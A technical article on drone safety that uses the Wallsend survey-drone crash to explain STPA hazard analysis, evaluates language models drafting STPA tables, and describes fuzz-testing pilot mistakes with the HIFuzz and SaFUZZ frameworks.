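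The drone took off on an automatic route. About 20 metres above the ground it stopped climbing, and a GPS-compass error appeared on the transmitter. The drone moved east-north-east at about 13 knots (6.7 m/s), which matched the speed and direction of the wind. The pilot selected return-to-home several times without effect. Within about ten seconds the drone had passed behind a line of trees. It kept a constant altitude while the ground rose beneath it, and 75 seconds after the error it hit the roof of a house and fell into the back garden. Nobody was there. The AAIB estimated that an object of more than 2 kg falling from that roof could kill a person wearing a hard hat.

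The pilot made no stick inputs at any point, although the radio link worked throughout and the drone would have responded to them.

DJI analysed the flight log and found that the compass heading disagreed with the heading calculated from GPS. It blamed magnetic interference, but the investigators never established the source. The disagreement made the flight controller switch to attitude (ATTI) mode, in which the drone stays level and keeps its height but drifts with the wind. Return-to-home needs both GPS and compass, so it was no longer available when the pilot selected it.

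Chambers and colleagues, citing a Forbes article, date this crash to 2020, the year of the official report, and write that the operator was at first unaware of the mode change. According to the AAIB, the pilot saw the error message and responded to it, but with a command that the drone could not carry out. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a louder warning helps a pilot who missed the message but may do little for one who read it and chose the wrong response.

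### Losses, hazards and the control structure

STPA has four steps. In the first, the analyst lists the losses that the people involved want to avoid, then the hazards that could lead to them. For a survey drone, the losses might be injury, property damage, and a failed survey. One hazard would be "the drone comes too close to people or buildings".

Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a part or a person in a hazard. "Compass failure" and "pilot distracted" are possible causes, and an analyst who starts with causes will probably overlook less familiar ones. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the drone must keep a minimum distance from people and buildings". A second constraint requires the crew to detect when the drone is too close and move it away.

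The second step is to draw the control structure, a map of commands and feedback. For one operator, one flight controller and one drone, it has five paths:

| From | To | What passes along the path |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Flight controller | Route, settings, flight mode, stick movements, return-to-home |
| Flight controller | Motors | A speed for each motor |
| Sensors | Flight controller | Position, heading, height, rotation, acceleration |
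| Flight controller | Operator | Map position, height, flight mode, battery level, warnings |
| Drone | Operator | Whatever the operator can see and hear directly |

A path on the map means only that a command or information can travel that way. It might arrive late or wrong, and the receiver might not act on it. At Wallsend, the trees cut off the last path after ten seconds, leaving the transmitter's screen as the pilot's only source of information.

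The operator and the flight controller both need a model of the drone to choose a command. The flight controller's model is its estimate of position, speed and attitude. The operator's is a mental model, which includes where the drone is, which mode it is in and what each control will do. Either model can be wrong, and the two can differ.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

In the third step, the analyst takes each command in turn and looks for situations in which it would lead to a hazard. STPA calls the result an unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas give four types, which apply to people and software alike:

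| Type | Operator: steering with the sticks | Flight controller: holding position |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The pilot does not steer while the drone drifts towards houses | The flight controller does not hold position while the pilot waits for a hover |
| Given wrongly | The pilot steers a drone that is out of sight among buildings | The flight controller corrects towards a false GPS position |
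| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The pilot starts steering after the drone has passed behind trees | The flight controller starts holding position when the wind has already carried the drone close to a crane |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The pilot releases the sticks before landing a drone that cannot hold position | The flight controller stops holding position in the middle of an automatic survey |

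The accident at Wallsend combined two of these entries. The flight controller stopped holding position during the survey, and the pilot did not steer.

Every entry must include the situation, because whether steering is safe depends on it. The entry must describe the actual situation rather than what the pilot believes. "The pilot does not steer while the drone is drifting" is a correct entry, but "the pilot does not steer because he thinks the drone is coming home" includes a cause, which belongs in the next step.

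Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe command as provably complete, meaning that any unsafe command must fall into one of them. An analysis that uses them can still be incomplete, because the analyst may leave a command off the list or fail to imagine a situation in which it is unsafe.

They also tell analysts to assume the worst case, so an analyst cannot delete an entry just because a safeguard exists. Someone analysing the survey drone before the accident might have crossed out "the pilot does not steer", reasoning that return-to-home would bring the drone back. Under the worst-case rule, the analyst would have kept the entry and then asked when return-to-home might be unavailable.

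### Where the operator's picture goes wrong

In the fourth step, the analyst writes scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could happen, and scenarios in which somebody gives a safe command but the aircraft does not carry it out. Wallsend needs one of each kind, because the pilot did not steer and the drone did not return home when told to.

Many scenarios come down to a gap between the operator's mental model and the real aircraft. When the gap concerns the flight mode, or what the mode does, the usual name for it is mode confusion. Such gaps can open in several places:

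- The sensor is wrong and the screen repeats the error, as when a false height estimate appears on the pilot's display.
- The screen shows a setting that the drone does not have. In a crash on a London construction site in February 2020, the AAIB found that the drone had probably not set its home point correctly, although the point looked right on the transmitter.
- The screen leaves out the fact that matters. McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, describe a ground station for a remotely piloted scale model of an Airbus A320. An indicator showed that the guidance computer was healthy and able to take control, but not whether it had done so.
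- Nobody has told the operator how the aircraft behaves. CHIRP's *AAIB-27040 accident report extract*, from a British confidential reporting programme, covers a police drone that drifted away over Poole in strong wind. One of its two batteries had disconnected, which lowered its top speed, and the user documentation did not mention this restriction.

At Wallsend, the error message on the screen was correct, but the pilot still had to work out that return-to-home was no longer available and that the sticks would work. The AAIB does not record whether the transmitter displayed anything when the drone did not respond to the command.

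The pilot knew about attitude mode, which training in 2018 had covered. The company's manual told pilots to announce the mode, hold a hover, check that they had control and bring the drone back. A few weeks before the Wallsend accident, the same drone had dropped into attitude mode after a GPS problem, and the pilot had landed it safely. The pilot was already using the sticks on that flight, but at Wallsend the drone was flying itself, so the pilot had to notice the problem, understand it and start flying within seconds. Both pilots flew mostly in automatic modes and had not practised for emergencies since their training.

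From this scenario an analyst could draw at least three requirements. The transmitter should state that return-to-home is unavailable and that the pilot must steer. Crews should practise going from automatic flight to attitude mode without warning. And the take-off point should leave room downwind, since a drone in attitude mode drifts by

distance = wind speed × time until the pilot steers

At 6.7 m/s, a pilot who takes ten seconds to respond needs 67 metres of clear view, plus room to stop, compared with about 20 metres plus stopping room for a pilot who takes three seconds.

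These requirements are easy to find once you know about the crash, but an analyst working beforehand would have had to pick them out from dozens of other commands and situations, and might have missed them.

### How separate analyses would miss the path

Suppose one engineer had analysed the drone's sensors and another the pilot's tasks. The first would have found that interference can distort the compass. The flight controller detects the disagreement with GPS and switches to a mode that needs neither sensor, and the pilot flies the drone home. The engineer would probably have given the failure a low risk score because it had a detection method and a fallback.

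The second engineer would have checked whether pilots could fly in attitude mode. These pilots had passed an assessment, taken an extra day of training that included the mode, and been given a written procedure. They would rarely need the skill, since the drone held its own position in normal flight, and they could always press return-to-home if they got into trouble.

Both conclusions are reasonable, but each depends on a safeguard that is lost in the failure the other engineer studied. The sensor analysis relies on the pilot to steer, while the human analysis relies on return-to-home, which the compass fault disables just when the pilot needs it. More sensors of the same kind would not have solved the problem either, because the drone had three GPS antennas and the interference affected its compass.

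In the control structure, a continuous path links the interference to the pilot's response. Interference corrupts the heading, and the flight controller changes mode. The mode change removes both position hold and return-to-home, but a pilot whose mental model still includes return-to-home keeps selecting it. These steps are simple to put in a fault tree once somebody has found them.

### Looking more closely at the person

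Basic STPA treats a human controller much like a software one, with a mental model in place of the software's estimate. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) argues that analysts needed more guidance on how people contribute to accidents, and proposes an extension called STPA-RC. STPA-RC traces a command from the information available to the controller, through detection, the mental model and the decision rule, to the action. It also covers outside factors, which are the design of the work for human use and the influence of organizations.

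These stages help locate the problem at Wallsend. The information was available, the pilot detected it, and the pilot pressed the intended button. The problem arose between detection and action, either from a mental model that still included return-to-home or from a habit of using it whenever something went wrong. The report does not establish which, though an interview about what the pilot expected might have.

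An analyst can trace the outside factors up to the regulator and add it to the top of the control structure. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) renewed a company's permission each year, and each pilot had to have flown at least two hours in the three months before. The Wallsend pilot had flown eight in the previous 90 days, but hours in automatic flight counted in full, so flying hours were poor feedback on the skill the pilot turned out to need.

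The AAIB recommended that the CAA require companies to practise emergencies routinely and to specify how pilots would stay competent at manual flying. According to the CAA's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* (2020), the regulator accepted the recommendation. It published a safety notice that "strongly recommends" regular practice, and told companies that their manuals must include practice schedules. The company also retrained its pilots. These measures address the pilot's skill, but they do not change what the transmitter displays when a pilot selects a function that is no longer available.

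### One operator and several drones

When one person operates several drones, the job shifts from flying to judging. Earlier studies found that one person could control four or five vehicles directly but supervise about twelve, so designers hand the detailed flying to software. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applied STPA to this arrangement. Leveson was one of the researchers, and the US Army funded the work.

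The analysis used a general model rather than a particular product. The operator states the aims of the mission, a fleet controller turns them into a plan for all the drones, and the operator approves or rejects the plan. Each drone's own flight controller then carries out its part. The losses considered were a failed mission, death or permanent injury, and damage to drones or equipment.

For the command "approve", the researchers found three kinds of unsafe action. The operator might fail to approve a plan that meets the mission's aims, approve one that does not, or approve a good plan so late that it no longer fits. The fourth type does not apply because approval is instantaneous.

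The full analysis produced 130 scenarios. The paper gives three for late approval:

1. A plan becomes urgent while it waits for the operator, and nothing tells the operator that it has.
2. The fleet controller revises the plan so often that the operator never finishes checking one version before the next arrives.
3. The plan goes out of date between approval and execution. The operator may have approved it long in advance, the radio link may be slow, or the system may have no way to detect that conditions have changed.

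None of these requires a broken part or a careless operator. In the second, a conscientious operator does worse than a hasty one, because the hasty one at least approves something.

The scenarios led to 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers. The first scenario led to the recommendation that the system must alert the operator when a task becomes urgent, and the second to the recommendation that constant revisions must never prevent the operator from responding. The questions include who must check that an approved plan is still suitable and when an operator may approve a plan in advance.

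The recommendations can pull against each other, which some invented timings show. If an operator needs 20 seconds to check a plan and a new version arrives every 15, the operator never finishes. Slowing the revisions to one every 30 seconds solves that problem. But if conditions change enough to spoil a plan after 25 seconds, and the radio link takes another 10 to deliver it, the approved plan reaches the drones 5 seconds too late. A safe design has to meet both conditions:

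checking time < time between revisions

checking time + delivery time < time the plan stays valid

For this reason, Johnson and colleagues advise repeating the analysis after each design change. A faster display or a simpler plan would help with both conditions, but changing the revision rate helps with only one.

Because the model is general, the findings are relevant to many systems, but nobody knows how often any of the 130 scenarios occurs. The paper does not test whether operators make fewer errors with a system that follows the 65 recommendations.

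The Wallsend crash suggests a further scenario for fleets. The crew launched a second drone to look for the first, and it also reported signal interference, so the pilot landed it at once. Interference across a whole site could push every drone in a fleet into attitude mode at the same time. A supervisor overseeing twelve self-flying drones could then steer only one by hand, and the other eleven would drift.

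### Time, broken parts and likelihood

The main practical complaint about STPA is the time it takes. McCafferty and Bumgardner of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials before they felt comfortable with the method. Their analysis of the scale-model aircraft covered 33 commands and found 73 unsafe control actions. It took significantly longer than the worksheet method flight-test teams normally use, although both researchers expect later analyses to go much faster.

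They thought the result was probably worth the time for a complex aircraft, since STPA is likely to identify more risks and better ways to reduce them. Part of the benefit came from the arguments the analysis caused. Every member of the team insisted that the flaps did not move during a roll command, but the documentation indicated that they did. The engineer who had programmed the controller confirmed that the command was in the code but switched off, so the team was right and the documentation was misleading.

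The analysis also found a hazard much like the one behind the 734-foot flight. If someone bumps the throttle while the guidance computer is flying, and the operator then switches the autopilot off, the aircraft responds to a throttle position that nobody chose. No display showed the throttle position. The team's remedy was for the operator to note the position beforehand and for the crew to keep clear of the throttle. Unlike an alert, this remedy relies on memory.

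A second weakness is that STPA gives little detail about how particular parts break. McCafferty and Bumgardner found it hard to identify specific hardware and software failures, and they could not use the analysis to check whether they had chosen the right batteries. This is partly because they chose to leave out component failures, which another team had already analysed. Leveson and Thomas do include failed sensors and other parts among the causes to consider in the fourth step. But a control structure naturally leads only as far as "the height reading is false", and somebody who knows barometers still has to list the ways one can give a false reading.

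The Dutch team also dropped any unsafe action that depended on several failures or on another unsafe action happening first. This kept the list manageable, but they noted that a full analysis should deal with such cases. A small company that copied the shortcut could miss the kind of combination it adopted STPA to find.

The third complaint is that STPA does not rank its findings by likelihood. This is deliberate. Leveson and Thomas argue that human and software behaviour is not random in the way a probability calculation requires, and they suggest ranking findings by the seriousness of the losses instead. McCafferty and Bumgardner found that leaving out probabilities improved their discussions, because people had to consider the circumstances in which an operator might take an action instead of saying that the operator "would never do that".

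That is a good reason to keep probabilities out of the search, but it is less convincing when a company has to decide what to fix first. Many of the 73 unsafe actions could destroy the aircraft, so ranking by loss would leave them tied. Rough probability ranges in a fault tree can separate them.

STPA has outperformed older methods in direct comparisons, but most of the evidence comes from its developers. Leveson and Thomas report in their handbook that many evaluations have compared it with fault trees, failure mode analysis and similar methods. In all of them, they write, STPA found every cause that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. In some cases, the system had been in a real accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause. That is a fair test of foresight, but the handbook gives no details of these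 evaluations and refers readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops.

They also say that STPA took much less time and money than the older methods, whereas the Dutch team found it slower. Both claims may be true, since a full fault tree for a complex aircraft takes far more work than a flight-test worksheet. A company that uses a simple worksheet should plan for extra time.

### Letting a language model fill in the table

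Much of the work in STPA is repetitive, which makes it an obvious task for a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that divides the work between a model and ordinary software. The model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. The software then creates four blank entries for every command, one for each type of unsafe action, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The model therefore cannot skip a type, but it can still leave out a command.

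One of their test cases was a controller that lands a drone automatically. Four models analysed it repeatedly, with these averages:

| Model | Entries for unsafe actions | Variation between runs (standard deviation) | Themes found, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 212 | 14.4 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 22.6 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 0 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60 | 6.9 | 8 |

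A fifth model, GPT-4o, averaged only 45 entries across the drone, a car's emergency brake and a medical pump.

The number of entries in each list mostly reflects how finely each model divided up the same drone, so the longest list is not necessarily the best. Each command has four entries, so 72 entries correspond to 18 commands and 212 to about 53. One model might have a single "descend" command where another has separate commands for speed, angle and flare. The theme scores don't show which list is best either, because a program assigned them by searching the text for certain words, and an analysis can contain all of those words but miss the hazard that causes the crash.

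Consistency has a similar limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same number of entries in every run, but a consistent model can still miss the same hazard each time. DeepSeek V3 varied so much that a company could get a noticeably different analysis by running it again. It also returned eight cut-off answers across the three test cases, which the tool recorded as "not applicable". The log shows the cut-offs, but a reviewer who reads only the table could mistake a missing answer for a considered judgement.

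Tetteh and colleagues did not have safety engineers analyse the same drone, so the study cannot show how many real hazards the models missed or how many useless entries they produced. All five models were more than a year old when the study came out. The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.8, analysed only AI software tools. On those tools, it and Claude Sonnet 4 together found all eight safety rules the researchers were looking for, while an older and weaker pair found three. Newer models would probably do better on drones too, but a count of entries would not show the improvement.

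A more informative test would be to give a model the description of a drone that later crashed and check whether its scenarios include the path to the accident. In the Wallsend accident, the pilot kept selecting return-to-home after a compass fault had disabled it. The accident used in the test would have to be too recent to appear in the model's training data. Until somebody runs such a test, a company can use a model to draft the table, but an engineer who knows the drone should check the list of commands first, since every later entry depends on it.

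## Testing the drone with human mistakes

Engineers can use hazard analysis to predict that a pilot might switch modes too late or select a function that no longer works, but they have to create the situation to find out what the drone would do. Ordinary test flights rarely include such mistakes because pilots try to avoid them. The Notre Dame team and its partners therefore adapted fuzz testing, a way of finding software bugs, to produce human mistakes in large numbers.

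### From random inputs to badly timed commands

In fuzz testing, a tool automatically feeds a program many varied and often malformed inputs and records which ones cause problems. In an example from PX4's *Fuzz Tests*, the tool passes arbitrary text to a device driver, which must never crash. The tester does not have to guess which text is dangerous.

A pilot's command is usually well formed. "Switch to Position mode" is a valid message whenever it arrives, but it can be dangerous depending on the drone's state, the timing or the position of the sticks. In a 2023 version of their work, Chambers and colleagues explain that tests of a physical system must therefore try the same action in different states and at different times.

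One sample test takes place in a 20-knot (10 m/s) northerly wind. The pilot raises the throttle during take-off and switches to Stabilized mode once the drone is flying. A mission commander then presses the return-to-launch button on a computer. Changing the wind, the order of the steps or the delay makes a new test. If the drone never reaches the state in which a step should happen, the test is invalid and counts as neither a pass nor a failure.

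Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021) had already varied users' commands, along with settings and physical conditions, with PGFUZZ, a tool that checks whether a drone or other robotic vehicle breaks written safety rules. They found 156 previously unknown bugs, and developers acknowledged 106 of them. But commands sent by software can't show how a pilot would understand the drone's response or what the pilot would do next.

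*A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (Agrawal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an accident in which a drone's altitude swung erratically during take-off, and the operator needed "an impossibly complex series of actions" to gain manual control before it fell. A simulated pilot could easily send those commands in the right order, so a recovery might pass in simulation even though no person could carry it out. The paper's test platform varies the weather and other conditions automatically, and it is designed to let people connect their own handheld controllers to the simulator.

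### Simulated pilots, then real ones

HIFuzz, the 2024 testing framework, has three stages: software replaces the pilot in a simulator, then people fly in the simulator, and finally people fly real drones. Chambers and colleagues applied it to their own search-and-rescue system. They reviewed 272 issue reports from the project and chose two real incidents as starting points. One was the 734-foot flight. In the other, a pilot took over in Stabilized mode with the throttle down, and the drone oscillated and landed hard.

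The researchers then listed what could vary: seven flight modes, six stages of flight, seven throttle positions, two wind conditions, several geofence settings and three human actions (changing mode, moving the throttle and stopping the motors). This gave about 160,524 possible configurations, not counting differences in timing.

The researchers ran 700 tests in simulation, or about one for every 229 configurations. Software stood in for the pilot and sent the same kinds of control messages as a transmitter. The researchers labelled a run abnormal if the drone flew too high, took too long, landed too fast, or did not finish its mission and disarm.

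Seven hundred tests can easily miss a rare fault. If 1 configuration in 1,000 triggers it, the chance that 700 randomly chosen tests all miss it is 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%.

A clustering program sorted the 700 runs into nine groups, each with similar inputs and outcomes. From each group that contained an abnormal run, the researchers took the most typical one. They also added unusual cases from the edges of the groups. Selecting 29 tests this way took about an hour. Two members of the team then repeated the tests in the simulator with a real transmitter, while a phone app told the pilot what to do and when.

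Four reviewers judged the results. They agreed at once on 17 of the 29 tests and had to discuss the other 12, and they finally classed 19 as problematic. The researchers then sorted the problems by type, and some tests had more than one:

| Problem | Tests |
|---|---|
| Autonomous software did not recognize the pilot's command | 7 |
| Pilot lost track of what the drone was doing | 6 |
| Transmitter sticks were in the wrong position | 5 |
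| Pilot changed mode at a bad moment | 4 |
| Pilot did not fly as the current mode required | 4 |
| Failsafe settings were missing or inconsistent | 3 |
| Drone changed mode without notifying the pilot | 3 |
| Transmitter offered a mode that the pilot should not use | 1 |

These counts don't show how often each problem occurs in flight, because the researchers picked the 29 tests for being interesting and told the pilot which actions to take. The table is more useful as a list of things to check on another system. The problem in the last row, for example, came from a transmitter switch that could select Offboard mode, after which the drone no longer responded to the transmitter. Anyone can check their own transmitter for such a switch in a few minutes.

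### A throttle stick with two correct positions

Two of the five tests with wrong stick positions involved the throttle. Both came from the conflict between the stick position for starting the motors and the one for taking over, which also contributed to the 734-foot flight. According to PX4's *Prearm, Arm, Disarm Configuration*, the default way to arm a drone is to hold the throttle at its minimum and the yaw stick at its maximum for one second.

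The team's redesigned take-off lets the stick stay in the middle throughout. But if the motors start in Stabilized mode with the stick at hover thrust, the drone could lift off immediately, with the crew still nearby. A company that copies the idea should test that case before allowing it. It should also check how its drones arm, since PX4's *Arm, Disarm, Prearm Configuration* lists a switch or button as an alternative to the stick gesture.

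The Notre Dame team confirmed the new take-off with a real drone. HIFuzz had produced only one or two field tests by then (the paper gives both numbers), and a single good flight is weak evidence against an intermittent fault. For several months, the team's system had a take-off bug that appeared about once in seven real take-offs and never in the simulator. One take-off had an 86% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing such a bug at least once, testers need 20 take-offs:

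1 − (6/7)²⁰ = 0.95

More simulation would not have helped, because the simulator did not contain whatever caused the bug.

### Who has control after a takeover

The most common problem in the table was that the drone's autonomous software did not recognize that the pilot had intervened. The pilot and the software then gave conflicting commands, which Chambers and colleagues call a "tug-of-war". The pilot used the kill switch in three tests. One drone landed at once, as intended, another flew back to its launch point, and the third crashed while the pilot and the software were competing for control. The reviewers also classed the return flight as problematic, because the switch was not supposed to cause it.

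Chambers and colleagues compare the conflict to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which automatic software pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. But the airliners' software acted on a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, while the drone's software failed to recognize a command. The drone needed a new rule rather than a better sensor. Its autonomous software had to stop giving commands once the pilot took over, and start again only when the pilot handed control back.

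A successful takeover can also end badly. In another test, the pilot followed the app's instruction and switched from Offboard to Stabilized mode mid-flight. The drone kept climbing, and it was 377 metres up and more than 550 metres away when the tester ordered it to land.

Chambers and colleagues attribute the climb to the drone's trajectory and momentum, but momentum alone cannot explain it. To coast upwards for 300 metres without thrust, a drone would have to start at √(2 × 9.8 × 300), or about 77 m/s. The motors must have kept producing substantial thrust, so the throttle stick's position mattered as well as the timing of the mode change. The team suggested moving the Stabilized switch to a less prominent place and adding software that recognizes a drone in free flight. An analyst should also address the stick position.

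### A judge for 11,160 tests

HIFuzz gave little help in finding out why a test had failed. SaFUZZ, which Chambers and colleagues published in 2026, automates more of that work. It has five main parts:

1. A hazard tree guides the tests. One researcher drew a tree with four branches: mode changes that fail, failsafes that fail, wrong throttle positions at takeover, and features that work separately but not together.
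2. A test specification lists the flight modes, mission stages, pilot commands, stick positions, delays and disturbances to combine, and which combinations can occur.
3. A planned flight takes the simulated drone through the states that the test needs. When the right state first appears, a timer starts, and the software sends the pilot's command after a random delay.
4. A decision tree judges each run as passed, failed or invalid.
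5. A fault tree shows the minimal cut sets behind a failure. To build it, the software groups similar failures and runs more tests around selected examples.

The decision tree is necessary because the right outcome depends on the command. If the pilot switches to Position mode, the drone should hover. If it completes its mission instead, the test has failed, but a judge that checked only for a completed mission would pass it. Building the tree took about six hours, plus one or two for corrections.

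The team wrote three specifications and ran 11,160 tests on the January 2024 version of Drone Response, its own multi-drone system. The tests took 248 hours on one desktop-class computer, or about 80 seconds each. Seventy-seven tests failed, and the software reduced them to 11 failure cases.

The system's lead software architect and one of the researchers then reviewed the 11 cases. They found seven faults in how Drone Response handled states or modes, one fault in PX4, and three false alarms. All three false alarms occurred because the decision tree did not account for PX4 treating some commands as a switch to Position mode. The team corrected the decision tree.

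A decision tree can also pass a bad flight. People find false alarms when they investigate failures, but they would have no reason to investigate a bad flight marked as passed. Testers should therefore inspect a random sample of passed and invalid runs too.

### Why the same command worked ten seconds later

One failure concerned a pilot who switches to Position mode during take-off. To investigate it, the software repeated the test 20 times in each of three ranges of delay:

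| Delay before the switch | Runs in which the switch failed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 second | 100% |
| 1 to 5 seconds | 65% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 0% |

The pilot's command and the mission stage were the same throughout. A tester looking only at this table might conclude that the software was slow or that the fault was random in the middle range.

The flight mode explains the pattern. Drone Response began each take-off in Stabilized mode and changed to Offboard mode a few seconds later. Every failure in the middle range happened while the drone was still in Stabilized mode, and no switch failed once it was in Offboard mode. The development team had not known this. The combination that causes the failure can be written as

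take-off stage · Stabilized mode · switch to Position mode

The delay mattered only because it determined which mode the drone was in. If delays in the middle range were spread evenly and the drone always changed mode at the same moment, that moment came after about

1 + 0.65 × (5 − 1) = 3.6 seconds

The estimate is rough because only 20 runs fell in that range. The 95% interval for the failure rate is about 43% to 82%, which puts the change between 2.7 and 4.3 seconds.

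A developer who knows that the mode causes the delays can make the software accept the command from the start. Someone who saw only the delays might instead tell pilots to wait five seconds before taking over, which would leave them without control if the take-off went wrong.

The example also shows why the overall 0.7% of runs that failed is not a failure rate for real flights. Only 10 of the 3,600 runs under the first specification failed, although the switch failed every time in the first second of take-off. So few runs may have exposed the fault because that specification paired take-off with Offboard mode, in which the switch works.

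### What happened on real drones

The team tried to reproduce six of the faults outdoors with a six-rotor drone. One person watched the software's state on a screen and told the pilot when to act.

| Fault in simulation | Result with a real drone |
|---|---|
| Land command ignored while hovering | Reproduced; the drone began to land, then flew to its next waypoint |
| Position mode ignored during take-off | Reproduced; the drone took off without giving the pilot control |
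| Offboard mode reactivated during landing, with an outdated target | Reproduced; the drone switched back and forth and nearly crashed |
| Return-to-launch ignored during take-off | Reproduced |
| Position mode delayed until after landing, following a fence-triggered return | Not reproduced |
| Position mode ignored after a fence warning | Not reproduced; the drone responded at once |
| GPS noise caused switching between landing and take-off | Not flown |
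| Motors did not disarm after landing in Stabilized mode (the PX4 fault) | Not flown |

The team did not fly the GPS test because satellite reception is hard to control, and it left out the Stabilized landing because the drone might crash. In the test that nearly ended in a crash, the pilot had to intervene to save the drone. The team had already found that danger in simulation, without risking any equipment.

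Both faults that failed to reproduce involved the geofence. Chambers and colleagues suspect that the simulator models the fence poorly, and they noticed that real drones often registered a breach earlier than expected. This explanation is plausible, but they do not report how many times they flew each test. If a fault appears in 65% of attempts, a single flight has a 35% chance of missing it. The two faults should therefore stay on the list as unconfirmed until someone repeats the flights or finds the cause in the simulator.

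### What ordinary testing had missed

To see whether normal development would have found the same faults, the researchers kept the January 2024 version unchanged and compared the SaFUZZ results with the developers' work over the next 18 months. They did not run the comparison tests until July 2025, so the findings could not influence the developers.

In that time, the developers made 889 recorded changes to the software. The researchers found 147 that mentioned a mode or state by name and identified four that fixed state errors. Those four changes repaired only one of the faults SaFUZZ found, the ignored land command. The architect, who also reviewed the list, knew of no others. The developers had therefore found only one of the eight real faults, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights.

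The comparison is somewhat unfair to the developers. One of the eight faults was in PX4, so they might not have fixed it in their own code, and a search for mode names could miss a fix with a vague description. But even without the PX4 fault, one out of seven is a poor result for a team that tested regularly.

In field tests, one missed fault nearly caused a crash and another left the pilot without control during take-off. These incidents are better evidence that the faults were serious than the drone's purpose is. Chambers and colleagues argue that the missed faults mattered because the system is for search and rescue, where failures can lead to deaths, but a rescue drone can have trivial bugs too.

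### Human error or design fault

Many of the failures these tests found were design errors rather than human errors. In five of the seven state faults in Drone Response, the drone ignored or delayed a reasonable command. If a pilot correctly switches to Position mode during a bad take-off and the drone then crashes, the design is at fault, even though the failure appears only when a person acts.

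Other cases belong under both headings, such as the misplaced throttle or a pilot who accidentally selects Stabilized mode because its switch is too prominent. To separate the two, an analyst can ask whether the action was reasonable given what the pilot could see, and whether a different design would have made it harmless.

If the flight log records only the drone's mode, an ignored command looks the same as no command, and an accident investigator may conclude that the pilot never tried to take over. The log should therefore record what the pilot commanded as well as what the drone did.

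### What scripted pilots leave out

The biggest gap in this evidence is that it includes no surprised pilots. In HIFuzz, two researchers from the team followed prompts in a simulator, knowing that something might go wrong, and the app told them which control to use. These tests can show that a command has a dangerous effect, but not how often an unprepared pilot would give it or how long recovery would take. HIFuzz also tested only the pilot's role, although mission commanders and safety officers can make mistakes too.

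Simulated pilots are even further from real ones because they don't get tired, misread a screen or freeze. SaFUZZ chooses its delays at random from a range, whereas real pilots' delays depend on what they notice. The effect on the takeover fault could be large. Suppose that 10% of takeovers in the first ten seconds come in the first second, 50% between one and five seconds, and 40% later. The share that fails is then

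0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0 = 43%

If the shares are 5%, 15% and 80% instead, only 15% fail. These shares are invented, and finding the true ones would require observing real pilots.

A scripted action also stops at a set point, while a real pilot might continue to respond. SaFUZZ's second specification included disturbances such as GPS noise together with a return-to-launch command, which is close to the situation at Wallsend. Such a test can show that the command has no effect, but not whether a pilot would keep pressing the button or move to the sticks.

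Both sets of published results come from tests on the group's own software. Chambers and colleagues worked out how HIFuzz would apply to a self-driving car platform and two other systems but did not run it on any of them. The particular faults may therefore be unusual, although any drone with autonomous software above its flight controller could have faults of the same kind. Chambers and colleagues also say that fuzz testing cannot guarantee to find every failure. For instance, SaFUZZ acts the first time a target state appears, so it could miss a fault that occurs only when the drone enters that state again.

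### Choosing tests and deciding when to stop

Testers cannot run every combination, so they should start with those suggested by past incidents and the minimal cut sets in the hazard tree. Next, they should test the moments when a pilot is most likely to take over, such as take-off, landing, a fence breach or the loss of a sensor. At each of those moments, they should try both the correct command and likely mistakes, because some of the worst faults appeared when the pilot did the right thing. Throttle tests should include positions just above and below neutral, where the stick looks correct but isn't.

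The number of conditions that must coincide gives a minimum for the number of tests. HIFuzz had seven modes, seven throttle positions, six stages of flight and six geofence actions. If every combination can occur, covering these values takes at least:

- 7 × 7 = 49 tests for every pair of values
- 7 × 7 × 6 = 294 tests for every set of three
- 7 × 7 × 6 × 6 = 1,764 tests for every set of four

The ignored switch during take-off depended on three conditions, so a well-chosen set of a few hundred tests could find a fault like it. The operator branch for the 734-foot flight had four conditions, and 700 tests could not have covered every combination of four. The tester should add the four-condition combinations from the hazard tree by hand.

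A language model can help to choose among the rest. *SaFliTe* presents a tool that gives a model the test's aim and the drone's state, then asks how relevant each proposed test is. Its developers tried it with GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B, which are all very old now, so current models should judge better. Using the ranking to decide which tests to run first is safer than using it to delete tests, since the most valuable ones may look unremarkable.

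A tester should start the timer when the drone enters a particular mode, not only when a mission stage begins, and test shortly before and after each mode change. During Drone Response's take-off, the tester would concentrate on the seconds around the switch from Stabilized to Offboard mode.

For a hazard that could injure someone, the tester can set a stopping point in advance. If a test never fails in n independent runs, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below roughly

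3 / n

Three hundred clean runs put the failure rate below about 1%, and at SaFUZZ's average of 80 seconds per run, they would take less than seven hours. This limit applies only to the conditions the tester sampled, so even a thousand clean runs without wind would not limit the failure rate in wind.

The tester also needs to know whether new kinds of failure are still turning up. The chance that the next failing run will reveal a new cause can be estimated with a standard method, Good–Turing, as the number of causes seen exactly once divided by the total number of failing runs. If 77 failing runs included four causes seen only once, the estimated chance would be about 5%. When that figure is low, more runs of the same specification will mostly repeat known faults, so it is better to test a new specification with different conditions.

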